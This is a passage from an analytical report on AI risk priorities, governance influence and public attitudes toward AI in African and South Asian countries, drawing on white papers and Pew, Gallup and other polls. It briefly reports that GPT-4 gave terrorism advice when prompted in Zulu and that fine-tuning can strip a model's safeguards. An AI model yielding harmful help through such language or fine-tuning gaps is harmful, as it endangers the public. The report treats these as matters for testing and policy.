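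The authors also do not divide neatly into two camps. *A new writing series* (Okolo, 2025), which opened the Brookings series, criticises a focus on "speculative existential risks" at the expense of present harms. Three months later, Okolo co-wrote a brief for the same series, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The two positions are consistent, because a risk can be real and still take up too much of the discussion.

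### An African map of the risks

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, an August 2025 white paper, adds local risks to the existing list in the most detail. Its 25 authors, including Abungu, use the three risk categories of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review for governments, and list the risks they see in Africa under each.

| Category | Risks on the African map | Example |
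|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Surveillance, manipulation of opinion, foreign influence, armed groups, fraud, abuse of women and girls | Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to pose as relatives and ask for mobile money |
| Malfunction | Unreliable or biased systems | Power cuts could stop a clinic's diagnostic tool in the middle of its work |
| Systemic risks | Lost jobs, strain on water and energy, electronic waste | A dump in Accra receives an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste |

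Some risk categories change meaning in the white paper. It lists dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies under malicious use, next to fraud and terrorism. It keeps the phrase "loss of control" in a heading, but the text below is about armed groups seizing military drones and using AI for propaganda. A reader who knew only this map would not learn that some researchers fear losing control of AI itself.

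The white paper's five-point plan would have African governments base AI policy on human rights and set up an African AI safety institute. Only 26.8% of the countries assessed in the region showed any activity on safety. The plan also calls for public AI literacy and an early-warning system for deepfakes and organised disinformation, backed by tests in at least 25 African languages. The African Union would hold a yearly forum, with a mandate of at least ten years, that could bargain jointly with technology companies. A research centre has since opened, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security*.

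### Model risks reach countries whatever their priorities

The main objection to replacing frontier risks with locally chosen ones is that a country's ranking of risks does not change its exposure to them. People can lose their savings to an AI scammer, for example, whether or not anyone in their country lists frontier AI as a risk. *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2025) cites United Nations estimates that criminal groups in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos run scam centres with hundreds of thousands of workers, many of them trafficked. AI lets each scammer hold more conversations at once and imitate voices and faces. When Ee and Kraprayoon wrote, an experimental AI agent could carry out a whole scam by itself 36% of the time, and agents have become much more capable since.

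The scam is a deployment risk too, because the victim's chance of recovering the money depends on banks and police. Orembo's distinction is therefore more useful for deciding which remedies to look for than for dividing risks between rich and poor countries. Local knowledge also improves model testing. Ee and Kraprayoon want cybersecurity tests to reflect how the scam gangs work. Wiaterek and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. A Zulu-speaking tester who finds such a gap in a model's safeguards protects people in South Africa and abroad.

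Much of the disagreement comes from treating "defining a risk" as a single task. Whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus is a factual question that experts, wherever they live, have to settle by testing. What a bank accepts as proof of income, or what a clinic does in a power cut, is also a factual question, but local people usually know the answer best. A country's people should decide which harms it tackles first with its own money. A ministry with three staff can sensibly start with lending apps, which it can regulate, even if it believes frontier AI is more dangerous in the long run. But it would be wrong to tell the public that the larger danger is a foreign fantasy.

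### Who speaks for local people

Most people who have proposed local definitions so far are researchers or officials, and what they call a risk varies with their position. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) summarises a roundtable on safe AI in Africa, where Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, spoke of foreign systems that create dependency and extract African data. Jonathan Shock, a professor, was more worried about disinformation around elections. At the Brookings webinar, Jam Kraprayoon said that officials in Southeast Asia seemed mainly anxious about missing out on AI, so their ministries might list being left behind as the first risk.

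A government can also define risk in ways that protect itself. The white paper says that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, and reports that Nigeria's government asked Twitter for access that would let it delete posts critical of the government. Yet the white paper's early-warning system would flag "incendiary narratives" in languages that nobody now monitors closely, which is what a government that wants to silence its critics would want. The plan's human-rights rules are meant to prevent abuse, but here too the government would be overseeing itself. Wiaterek and colleagues recognise the danger and say that control over AI should serve people's well-being and not "authoritarian tendencies".

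Local people disagree even when no government is involved. One picture that participants reported to Rastogi and colleagues showed a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. Some residents would take this as an insult and others as a friendly gesture, and a rule against it would favour one side. Local people can also write narrow definitions. *Astra* counts something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. This includes caste bias but excludes a welfare office that offers no appeal, because no new version of the software can create an appeals tribunal.

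These problems are a reason to ask more kinds of people, including people rejected by a lending app. They do not make the imported list of risks more legitimate, since a small group of experts and companies wrote that one too.

### What each version would put in a campaign

A campaign that replaced frontier risks with local ones would teach people how to find out whether a machine made a decision about them, demand a reason and complain. It might also cover who owns their data and how much water a planned data centre would use. Much of this would be immediately useful. But people would learn little about what more capable systems could do, and their officials would go to international talks on frontier AI without public opinion behind them.

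A campaign that added local risks would cover the same topics and use familiar cases to explain the less familiar ones. A session on mobile-money fraud could start with a cloned voice, go on to an AI agent that runs the whole scam, and end by asking who tests such agents before companies release them. This takes longer, and people at a one-hour session may remember only the most frightening part. The white paper's literacy point comes closest to this approach. It proposes free online courses in several languages, lessons in schools and campaigns for particular occupations. It focuses mostly on spotting AI-generated falsehoods and less on how to challenge a decision by a bank or ministry, although the paper's map includes biased lending.

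Whether local people get to define the risks depends on the order of a session as well as its content. Rastogi and colleagues taught their students the standard types of AI harm first and then asked for local examples. People who have just learned a list of harms tend to give examples that fit it, so organisers who want to hear about other risks should ask participants what has gone wrong before teaching them the standard types.

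## The view that effort is better spent elsewhere

Campaigns about AI risk, whether imported or local, use money and officials' time that could go to something else. People who put growth first would spend both on electricity, internet connections and skills. Others worry about frontier AI but think awareness work does more good in the few countries where companies build it. The two arguments are independent, so a finance minister can want growth first without having any opinion on superintelligence.

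### Growth and access first

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian investor who funds start-ups by young African entrepreneurs, makes the case for growth most bluntly. He told an audience in London in November 2025 that Africa "should not even talk about AI" while ordinary electricity is unavailable, according to the Tony Elumelu Foundation's *Our Founder, Tony O. Elumelu CFR’s Full Remarks on CNN’s Global Perspective*. In Heirs Holdings' *The Inequality Gap Threatens to Dim Africa’s Bright AI Future*, he writes that some 600 million Africans have no electricity and that Nigeria generates about 5,000 megawatts for more than 200 million people. That is about 25 watts per person, enough for two or three light bulbs. Nurses at a clinic without power cannot run a diagnostic tool, so a course on the tool's errors would be no use to them.

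Elumelu is looking for investors in African infrastructure, so he has a business interest in putting power first, but the shortage is real. The United Nations page *From policy to progress*, from UNSDG, gives almost the same number of people without electricity as he does. Elumelu also doesn't want governments to ignore AI altogether. In allAfrica's *Africa Must Be Included in Global Digital, AI Revolution*, he asks for African representatives wherever people are writing the rules for AI.

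Ethiopia is similarly poor, but its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, sees this as a reason to move quickly on AI. He called AI "the engine of transformation" at a meeting in May 2025, according to the African Union, which has since made him its champion for AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) quotes a shorter statement of his view, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI".

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, most fears adopting AI too late, but he also supports some regulation. He has asked for "agile regulation" and African ownership of data, according to *PM Says AI Can Drive Inclusive Prosperity in Africa*, a report by the state news agency, ENA. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Leads AU Push to Harness AI for Peace* (2026) reports that his foreign minister called adopting AI a necessity at an African Union meeting in April 2026 and also warned about disinformation, cybercrime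 and terrorist use.

Development economists make the same argument with more evidence. The World Bank describes progress in development as the slowest in 75 years and AI as a rare chance to speed it up. Its chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls AI a "lifeline" in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026), and says countries can benefit without large models or big data centres of their own. The main reason is that a country can take generations to train enough doctors, engineers and agronomists, while AI could supply some of their knowledge much sooner, according to the UN's *World Bank / World Development Report*, a video about the Bank's findings.

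The Bank's estimates for jobs also support adoption. The National (2026) reports them as productivity gains of 16.2% in developing countries and 18.7% in advanced ones, but the figures make more sense as the share of jobs that AI could make more productive. The Bank's estimate of automation risk is much lower in poorer countries, so on that reading they have between three and four jobs that AI could improve for each one it threatens, compared with about 1.3 in rich countries.

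These figures describe what AI could do if people had it. *World Bank Tells Ethiopia to Adopt and Adapt AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the Bank expects only a small immediate effect on jobs in Ethiopia and points to weak digital infrastructure and a shortage of skills. That weakens the case for worrying about Ethiopian jobs now, but it also means the gains will take a while to arrive.

An example with invented numbers shows why delay worries economists. If AI raised a country's growth from 3% to 4% a year, its income after 20 years would be about 21% higher than without AI. If fear or regulation held up all adoption for two years, income in every later year would be about 2% lower than without the delay, which is a lot of money for a poor country. But holding up all adoption for two months would lower later income by less than 0.2%, and a two-month check on one welfare system would not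 hold up all adoption. The argument is therefore strong against rules that stop adoption in general but weak against checks on particular systems.

Alarm about AI can do harm even when it doesn't lead to a rule. Imagine a clinic where 100 patients have tuberculosis. A nurse working alone finds 50 of them, and a nurse with an AI tool finds 80. A newspaper then reports that the tool missed 20 people, which is true, and the clinic stops using it. The clinic now misses 50. A campaign that teaches people about AI's errors could easily have this effect if it doesn't compare them with the errors people make.

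People who put growth first disagree about what to fund. The World Bank recommends that countries first adopt available tools, then adapt them to local conditions, and only later try to advance the frontier. Ethiopia is already setting up a university of AI and has invited Russian institutions to teach there, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia* (2026). A column in the Ethiopian newspaper Addis Fortune (2025) calls the decision "staggering" because the government had recently decided to open no new universities and existing ones already teach the foundations. Governments can therefore misspend scarce money on AI even if they spend none of it on risk.

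The Bank takes the risks seriously, and warns that AI could concentrate market power, weaken trust in public institutions and create new dangers for safety and rights unless governments act deliberately. Its economists and the people who run awareness campaigns disagree mainly about how much time a small ministry should spend on these dangers, and when.

### Whether safety can wait

Economists call something a luxury good if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Iluobe and Selvan consider the idea that AI safety is a luxury good for governments, so that a state lacking hospitals, schools and power would be sensible to leave AI's risks for later. They think the idea has some merit but is incomplete, for two reasons.

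One reason given by people who hold this view is that many of AI's harms have already arrived, including disinformation, misuse of surveillance and lost jobs, while technological dependence is building up now. Their examples from elections vary in strength. Altered audio clips and social media bots helped to inflame ethnic tension during Kenya's 2022 election, but people can alter a clip without AI. OpenAI's report of attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election is more relevant, although an attempt is not evidence that any votes changed.

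The other reason is that politics helps create the conflict between safety and growth. Iluobe and Selvan cite research that found large technology firms influence which issues governments prioritize. Officials who hear about AI mainly from the companies selling it will hear mostly about opportunity. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that the trade-off is "largely artificial".

A ministry with three people working on technology has to choose between drafting an AI bill and running a tender for rural broadband, no matter who set its priorities. Waiting can also help, because a country that uses little AI can see which foreign rules work and copy them. If addressing AI's risks required a separate office with its own staff, delaying that work would often be reasonable.

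Much of the useful work does not need a separate office, and the case for doing it early is strong. Iluobe and Selvan argue that infrastructure, contracts and institutions are difficult to change once they are in place. For example, a government buying a digital identity system can insist, while several companies are still bidding, on a right to move the data to another supplier and a way for citizens to correct mistakes. Once ten million people have enrolled, the supplier can charge heavily for either, or refuse. Someone at the ministry has to read the contract before signing it anyway, so checking for these terms adds little work. The World Bank also wants countries to avoid deeper dependence on any single supplier.

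The reply is weaker for frontier risks. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, which come from existing systems, from "structural" ones, which may grow as AI becomes more capable. Structural risks include AI concentrating power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic control, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. Most of the harms they describe as already present are proximate, as are most of the risks mentioned in the African government documents they examined.

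Dependence on foreign suppliers is a partial exception, since it is structural and has already begun. But negotiating good contracts does not help a government prevent a company elsewhere from losing control of a very capable system. Iluobe and Selvan agree that national parliaments cannot govern structural risks alone. Their remaining argument on frontier AI is that a few countries are writing the international rules now, and countries that join later will have to accept them.

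A better reason to call frontier risks urgent is that AI has advanced faster than most people expected. A disaster caused by advanced AI could happen before every village has electricity. This is a reply to people who think the danger is too distant to matter, but not to those who accept that it is close and doubt that a poor country can do anything about it.

### The argument that a few companies and governments decide

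The premise of this view is hard to dispute. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's report, says in the UN video that only a few countries and companies have the resources to advance the frontier. Those companies answer to their investors, their customers and their home governments. An American or Chinese law can require a developer to test a model before release, while a law in Malawi can at most affect how people there use it.

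Few people defend this view openly. Abungu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on whether "bystander" countries can shape AI, describe it as an assumption behind most research on governing catastrophic AI risk, which concentrates on the United States, China and Europe. The clearest sign they give is a September 2023 hiring notice in which Open Philanthropy, then the largest grant-maker in the field by their account, said it preferred candidates for its AI policy jobs who specialised in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom or China. Open Philanthropy may have preferred them simply because those places were writing laws at the time, so the notice does not show that it thought work elsewhere was useless.

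Rough numbers can illustrate the argument for spending effort elsewhere. The influence of a campaign in a poor country must pass from citizens to their government, then to its allies, and then to a company or great power. If each of these three steps has a one-in-five chance of success, the campaign works less than 1% of the time. A campaign aimed at American legislators might need only one step, and even with a one-in-twenty chance it would be about six times as likely to succeed.

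Cost could reverse the result. If the campaign in the poor country cost a tenth as much, the same budget would pay for ten of them, and together they might have a slightly better chance than the one in Washington. Podar's point that few people work on AI policy in these countries also favours spending there. Nobody has measured the chances in this comparison, and small changes to them reverse the result. So the argument gives good reason to expect influence to be greatest near the developers, but much weaker reason to spend everything there.

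This view also applies only to how companies build AI, since awareness work in Washington won't reach the officials who decide how police and welfare offices in poor countries use it.

### Where India and Singapore might have influence

Abungu and colleagues answer that the premise is partly wrong. They describe several ways countries outside the usual list could affect the development of dangerous AI, starting with hosting its training. In 2023 India had 18 government-built supercomputers, and the best of them, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world. Nvidia and the Indian company Reliance had agreed to build something more powerful, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in India over ten years. Training a leading model then required a site with a capacity of at least 10 megawatts, which some data centres in India, Singapore and South Africa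 had already reached or would soon reach.

A host government could let developers use a public supercomputer only if they report large training runs and pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. It could also require private operators to check who their customers are, and it could inspect data centres at random and fine operators that hide a training run.

This mechanism is plausible for India but depends on several conditions. Training has needed far larger sites since 2023, so a 10-megawatt data centre no longer gives a country much influence. Developers have preferred to train near home, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in Iowa, and a company that dislikes Indian rules can go elsewhere. The paper also assumes that India will keep getting the most powerful chips, which is partly up to the American government. Abungu and colleagues themselves think American regulation would remain the main control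 over American companies that train abroad.

The next mechanism relies on the people who rate and label AI outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback, many of whom work in lower-income countries. Sama, an American company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, hired Kenyans to label data for OpenAI at about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise minimum wages, require psychological support and tax the industry. These measures would improve the workers' conditions and, by making training more expensive, might slow the development of highly capable AI.

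Higher pay would likely help workers, but it probably wouldn't affect frontier AI much. Employing a thousand people at $15 a day for 250 days a year costs $3.75 million. Doubling their pay would add another $3.75 million, which is under 0.1% of the $4 billion maximum Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2023. The work can also move to a cheaper country. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that rich companies may pay the extra cost, and that their argument would no longer apply if developers replaced human raters with AI feedback, as developers have since done for much of this work. Human feedback is also one of the ways developers make models safer, so raising its cost might leave a company with a model that is just as capable but less well behaved.

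The third mechanism is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It takes far less computing power than training from scratch, so a skilled team can change a downloaded model cheaply and may weaken its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. India has many people with these skills. According to 2022 figures, its developers contributed 24.2% of AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, compared with 14% from the United States. Over the same period, India produced one significant AI system and the United States produced 16. Indian engineers were therefore much better placed to alter powerful models than to build them.

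Abungu and colleagues propose requiring these developers to assess the risks of what they produce and report problems to the government. Anyone whose version matched the leading models would also have to build in monitoring and, if the assessment found severe risk, get official approval before release. The researchers concede that this requires a capable regulator, which many countries lack, but think India and Singapore could manage it because they collect taxes competently. The rule would be useful for Indian companies that want to obey the law, but would do little about anonymous developers, who can download the same model anywhere.

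Singapore is a high-income country, so its influence is poor evidence of how much lower-income countries can have. In the index of AI capacity that Abungu and colleagues use, South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya ranked 55th, 60th and 62nd (last), and most African countries did not appear. Computing sites and fine-tuning give some influence to India and perhaps to Brazil and a few others, but almost none to Burundi.

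### What growth-first politics could do to frontier rules

Countries with no data centres or AI industry can influence AI policy only through coalitions. Abungu and colleagues argue, based on earlier negotiations such as those on climate change and drug patents, that poorer countries have most influence when they unite behind a simple account of what is at stake. They worry about which account these countries will choose for AI.

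Governments that come to believe highly capable AI is essential to their development might oppose strict international rules, relax privacy and labour laws to attract developers, and offer sites for training that other countries would refuse. Abungu and colleagues saw signs of this belief in 2023. One report they cite drew on a projection that AI could double growth in countries like the United States and China by 2035, and argued that even a fraction of this would transform African economies.

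Supporters of the growth-first argument could therefore affect frontier AI without ever thinking about it. This is the most convincing part of the 2023 paper, because obstructing a rule usually takes less power than writing one. A poor country may be unable to make an American company test its models, but fifty poor countries could greatly weaken a treaty that requires testing. Great powers can avoid this by agreeing among themselves, though Abungu and colleagues expect countries left out of the talks to distrust the result and cooperate less.

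The proposed remedy is to brief people who influence government decisions, for example at training conferences, on what advanced AI could do for development and what could go wrong. This is much narrower than a public campaign. The most important people to brief are Indian officials who set conditions for data centres and diplomats from any country that will vote on international rules. A radio series in Malawi about deepfakes may protect its listeners from fraud, but it would affect frontier AI only if those listeners cared how their diplomats voted and had some way to tell those diplomats.

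## What people in lower-income countries already know and fear about AI

People who plan to teach the public about frontier AI and people who warn that alarm will slow adoption both make assumptions about what the public already knows. Pollsters have started to measure this. People in poorer countries are far less likely to have heard of AI, and most of those who have are hopeful about it. They worry mainly about jobs, fraud and who controls their personal data. The numbers vary a great deal depending on whom the pollsters questioned and how.

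### How many people have heard of AI

The best comparison by income is in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between February and May 2026, and about 8,600 Americans in two separate surveys. It then compared 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, excluding the West Bank and East Jerusalem because of gaps in the economic data. The figures below are medians, so half the countries in each group are above the figure and half are below it.

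| Share of adults who | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| have heard nothing about it | 9% | 28% |
| expect fewer jobs in their country over 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| are unsure what it will do to jobs | 22% | 34% |
| expect a wider gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| are more concerned than excited | 40% | 31% |
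| are more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |

Pew's comparison includes no low-income countries. Its middle-income group runs from Bangladesh and Kenya to Argentina and Malaysia. Awareness in low-income countries is probably lower still, because it rises with national income. Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* reports a correlation of 0.74 between GDP per person and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

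Only 4% of adults in Bangladesh have heard a lot about AI, compared with 56% in Japan. Awareness can change quickly. In Nigeria, the share who have heard a lot rose by 14 percentage points in a year, the largest increase in any of the 25 countries that Pew had also surveyed in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Awareness also varies widely within countries. In the Philippines, 53% of people in better-off households have heard a lot, compared with 26% in poorer ones. In Indonesia, awareness rose by 19 points in a year among young people but did not change among those over 50.

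Gallup, another American pollster, has surveyed some of the countries that Pew missed. It is working with Microsoft on a survey of 140 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports results for the first 37. In the median country, 81% of adults were aware of AI and 43% had ever used it (Gil, 2026, *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*).

Bangladesh is far below both medians. Gallup surveyed 1,000 people there aged 15 and over between April and July 2026. It found that 64.2% did not know about AI, 25.7% knew about it but had never used it, and 10.1% had used it at least once, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *বাংলাদেশে ৬৪% মানুষ এআই সম্পর্কে জানে না*. Only three of the 37 countries ranked lower. Malawi, a low-income country, was last: 88% of adults were unaware of AI and 2.8% had ever used it. The other two were Afghanistan,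 where 8% had used it, and Comoros, where 8.7% had. Their differences from Bangladesh are within the margin of error.

Lack of internet access is one likely reason some people have never used AI, although Gallup did not ask them why. According to government figures that Prothom Alo cites, nobody uses the internet in more than four in ten Bangladeshi households.

### How many adults a percentage stands for

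Gallup asks about awareness first and skips the questions on use and attitudes for anyone who has not heard of AI. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that the survey has to work in many countries where few people use the technology yet. Skipping these questions is sensible, since a person who has never heard of AI can only guess whether it makes them hopeful. But it means that every attitude figure is a share of the people who have heard of AI, who can be a small minority in poor countries.

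Multiplying a percentage of people who are aware of AI by the share of adults who are aware gives a percentage of all adults. In Bangladesh, 64.2% of adults are unaware of AI, which leaves 35.8%. If half of those who are aware worry about AI, about 18% of all adults do (0.5 × 35.8% = 17.9%). A headline reporting that "half of Bangladeshis worry about AI" would overstate the number of worried people almost threefold.

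The same correction changes how countries compare. Among adults who know about AI, 34% in Bangladesh and 36% in the United States expect it mostly to help their country. But 98% of Americans know about AI and far fewer Bangladeshis do, so as shares of all adults, the figures are about 12% in Bangladesh and 35% in the United States.

The 18% is also a poor guide to what Bangladeshis would think if everyone knew about AI. If the people who already know about it kept their opinions, the share who are worried could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the others became worried, to 82%, if all of them did. Pew also finds that people who have heard a lot about AI tend to be younger, richer and better educated than others in their country. Comparing aware Bangladeshis with aware Americans therefore means comparing a fairly privileged minority with almost a whole population.

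The attitude questions also have few respondents. In Malawi, with 1,000 interviews and 12% awareness, only about 120 people answer them. Even if these people were a random sample, a result of 50% could be off by about nine points in either direction.

### Hopes and fears about jobs, fraud and data

In 34 of the 37 countries Pew surveyed, more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. Indians are among the least pessimistic. In India, 29% expect fewer jobs, 21% expect more, 12% expect little difference and 35% are unsure, according to ETV Bharat's *AI And Its Impact On Jobs* (2026). In some middle-income countries, at least 40% of people are unsure. Pew thinks opinion on AI "may still be taking shape".

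Gallup asked people how AI made them feel and found more optimism. On average, 72% said it made them curious, happy or excited, and 41% said it made them worried, sad or angry, according to Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*. People could report both kinds of feeling. Among those who know about AI, majorities in 25 of the 37 countries expect it to improve their daily lives, and majorities in 18 expect it to help their country, as Semafor's *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (2026) reports. Seven of the eight most worried countries were rich Western ones. Despite this optimism, only 36% of people in the median country trusted AI completely or a lot to give accurate information, though a majority did in Nigeria.

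In South Africa, the Human Sciences Research Council added questions on AI to its yearly survey of social attitudes. Fieldworkers interviewed more than 3,000 people over 16 in all nine provinces, each in the official language they preferred. Of those interviewed, 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little, according to The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). Most people who had heard of it had done so through social media, and only 4% had learned about it in formal education.

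Nearly 47% of the South Africans surveyed thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% were neutral. If the 47% excludes people who had never heard of AI, it amounts to about 30% of all adults. Their main fears were losing work to machines and being scammed. They also wanted limits on AI that cares for patients without supervision. They worried less about AI taking over than about how to use it or whether they could get it.

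A 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 covers ten countries in Africa and South Asia, including several that Pew left out, with the United Kingdom included for comparison. The charity Restless Development ran it with researchers from Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Cambridge. In allAfrica's *What Will AI Do for Us?* (2026), the researchers describe young people in the poorer countries as generally more optimistic than their Western peers. Nearly 80% of all participants expected AI to improve their education, and half expected it to improve their job prospects within five years. However, between 32% and 50% in each country worried about its effect on their future income, according to Stuff, a South African technology site that republished the findings. The sample averages fewer than 200 people per country, so some of the variation between countries may be chance.

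These young people also had complaints that a general question about AI would miss. A Ugandan said that AI could barely spell or use correct grammar in Luganda, the country's most widely spoken Indigenous language. Others called the tools "Americanised". In most of the ten countries, women were more concerned than men, above all about who owns their data. Most participants saw AI safety as more a governance problem than a technical one, and they overwhelmingly wanted governments, not companies, to set the rules.

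In a 2025 United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) survey of 21 countries, more than six in ten people in developing countries had faith that AI systems serve the best interests of society, according to The Star's *Study*. In China, 83% did. The Star's headline puts trust highest in "low-income nations", but the UNDP sorted countries by its Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. Most of the trusting countries score "high" on that index, and the poorer examples, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, are lower-middle-income countries. The UNDP did not explain the pattern, and its question does not measure whether trusting people are easier to manipulate, as Abungu and colleagues worry.

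### What changed after 2021

Five years ago people in poorer countries were the most pessimistic. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, 51% of people in Eastern Africa thought AI would mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*. The figure was 35% for low-income countries and 34% for lower-middle-income ones. In Eastern Asia, 13% thought AI would mostly harm people and 57% thought it would mostly help.

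The poll took place before ChatGPT came out, when few people anywhere had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation. Being able to try one since then may have replaced vague fear with a practical interest in using chatbots for homework and job applications. The question may also have caused part of the fear. It offered a choice between "mostly help" and "mostly harm", and many people in Eastern Africa had probably never heard of AI, so they could reasonably have chosen harm for a powerful foreign technology.

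Both explanations are plausible, and nobody has asked the same people the same question in both periods, so the size of the real change is unknown. Some of the 2021 pattern has lasted. That year, Southern Asia and Northern Africa were also regions where more people expected harm than help, and in 2026 Bangladesh came last and Egypt second last in Gallup's results on whether AI would help the country.

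Egypt is the hardest case to interpret. The UNDP counted it among the trusting countries in 2025. A year later, Gallup found that only 35% of Egyptians who knew about AI expected it to help Egypt, and that negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Awareness had meanwhile tripled to 65%, according to an Egyptian Cabinet poll in which people worried about privacy, lost jobs and relying too much on AI (CairoScene, *AI Awareness Among Egyptians Triples to 65% in 2026*, 2026). The two pollsters asked different questions, so the results don't establish that Egyptians became warier as they learned more. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell also suggests that people already under a lot of stress may carry it into their answers about AI (Gault, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 2026).

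### Why surveys give different answers

The largest differences come from who is in the sample. The table gives three measures of AI use in Kenya, all published in 2026.

| Whom the figure covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Online adults | Any AI tool in the past month, including AI built into office software | 97.5% |
| All adults, in Gallup's survey | Ever having used AI | about 23% |
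| People aged 15 to 64, in Microsoft's estimate | Using a generative AI tool | 8.7% |

iAfrica's *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* says that the choice of population explains most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures, since only about 40% of Kenyans are online. But 97.5% of 40% is 39%, which is still more than four times Microsoft's figure. The rest must come from the broader definition and from the kind of person who joins an online panel. Gallup's figure points the same way. If every Kenyan who has ever used AI is online, they make up less than 60% of online Kenyans.

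Online surveys largely miss the poorest people, who are often not online. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online. More than 80% of the employees surveyed in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Nigerians in this sample were more urban and better educated than the population. Gallup found that only about 20% of Nigerians had ever used AI. The Melbourne researchers say that differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education, but adjustment cannot supply answers from people who are not online. The same survey makes people in poorer countries look better informed than people in rich ones, the reverse of Pew's finding. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in advanced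 economies report less AI training and literacy than people in emerging ones.

The youth survey has a similar problem. Two-thirds of its participants use AI every day, although many said that high data costs limited their access. Young people use AI more than their parents do, but a sample with so many daily users cannot be typical of young people in countries where most adults have never tried it. The survey is useful for learning what young users worry about, but not for estimating how many young people are worried.

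The wording of survey questions matters nearly as much. Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Many took AI to mean chatbots and left out other kinds, such as search tools or the systems businesses use to make predictions. An abstract definition confused them, so Gallup now describes AI through common uses, such as writing text and making images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know. This makes the answers clearer, but they cover less of AI. A trader whom a bank's scoring model has rejected, as in Orembo's example, could truthfully tell Gallup that they have never heard of AI.

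The same interviews showed that people dislike choosing between hope and worry. An Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African was proud of using ChatGPT in his company, but he was worried about jobs and afraid that AI would "kill us" because it knows people's weaknesses. Gallup therefore asks about each feeling separately. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer. The 2021 poll made people choose between help and harm, so it would have recorded only the South African's hope or only his worry.

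Question wording may also explain why heavy AI users seem calm in one survey and anxious in another. In almost every country Gallup polled, the heaviest users were the least worried. In the youth survey, daily users were more worried than others about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Gallup asked how AI makes people feel, while the youth survey had questions about particular problems. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can be comfortable with it and still have specific objections to the company behind it.

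Surveys also differ in how they treat people who have not heard of AI. BOOM's *India Ranks Lowest in Global Awareness of AI, Pew Survey Finds* reports that in 2025 only 46% of Indians had heard anything about AI, yet 89% trusted their country to regulate it. If the 89% covers all adults, at least 43% trusted the government to regulate something they had not heard of, and were probably expressing general trust in the government. If it covers only people who had heard of AI, it amounts to about 41% of adults. Either way, the 89% figure is weak evidence that Indians have thought about AI regulation and approve of it.

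Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that fewer than half of people in both Kenya and India were aware of AI. Opinion is changing fast, so a two-year-old survey may be out of date. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points, the steepest rise in any of the 30 countries the polling firm Ipsos surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by only two.

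### Whether low concern means low awareness

Two explanations for the lower concern about AI in poorer countries each have some support. Campaigners can attribute it to a lack of knowledge that education would fix, while economists who prioritise growth can see it as good judgement, since people whose jobs AI is less likely to automate have less to fear.

The evidence that people worry less about AI because they know less about it is strongest on jobs. In about half of the countries Pew surveyed, people who have heard a lot about AI are more likely than others to expect job losses, and people who have heard less are generally more likely to be unsure. In many middle-income countries, richer and better-educated people expect job losses more often, largely because poorer people more often say they do not know. In the United States, expectations of job loss have risen along with awareness.

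The Philippines has a large call-centre industry, yet Pew lists it among the countries where fewer people expect job losses from AI. A majority of Filipinos under 35 have heard a lot about AI, compared with about a fifth or fewer of those over 50, and the younger group is 25 percentage points more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. Some of this gap reflects self-interest, because people over 50 will have retired before most of the losses arrive. But older Filipinos are unlikely to have examined the danger to call centres and dismissed it.

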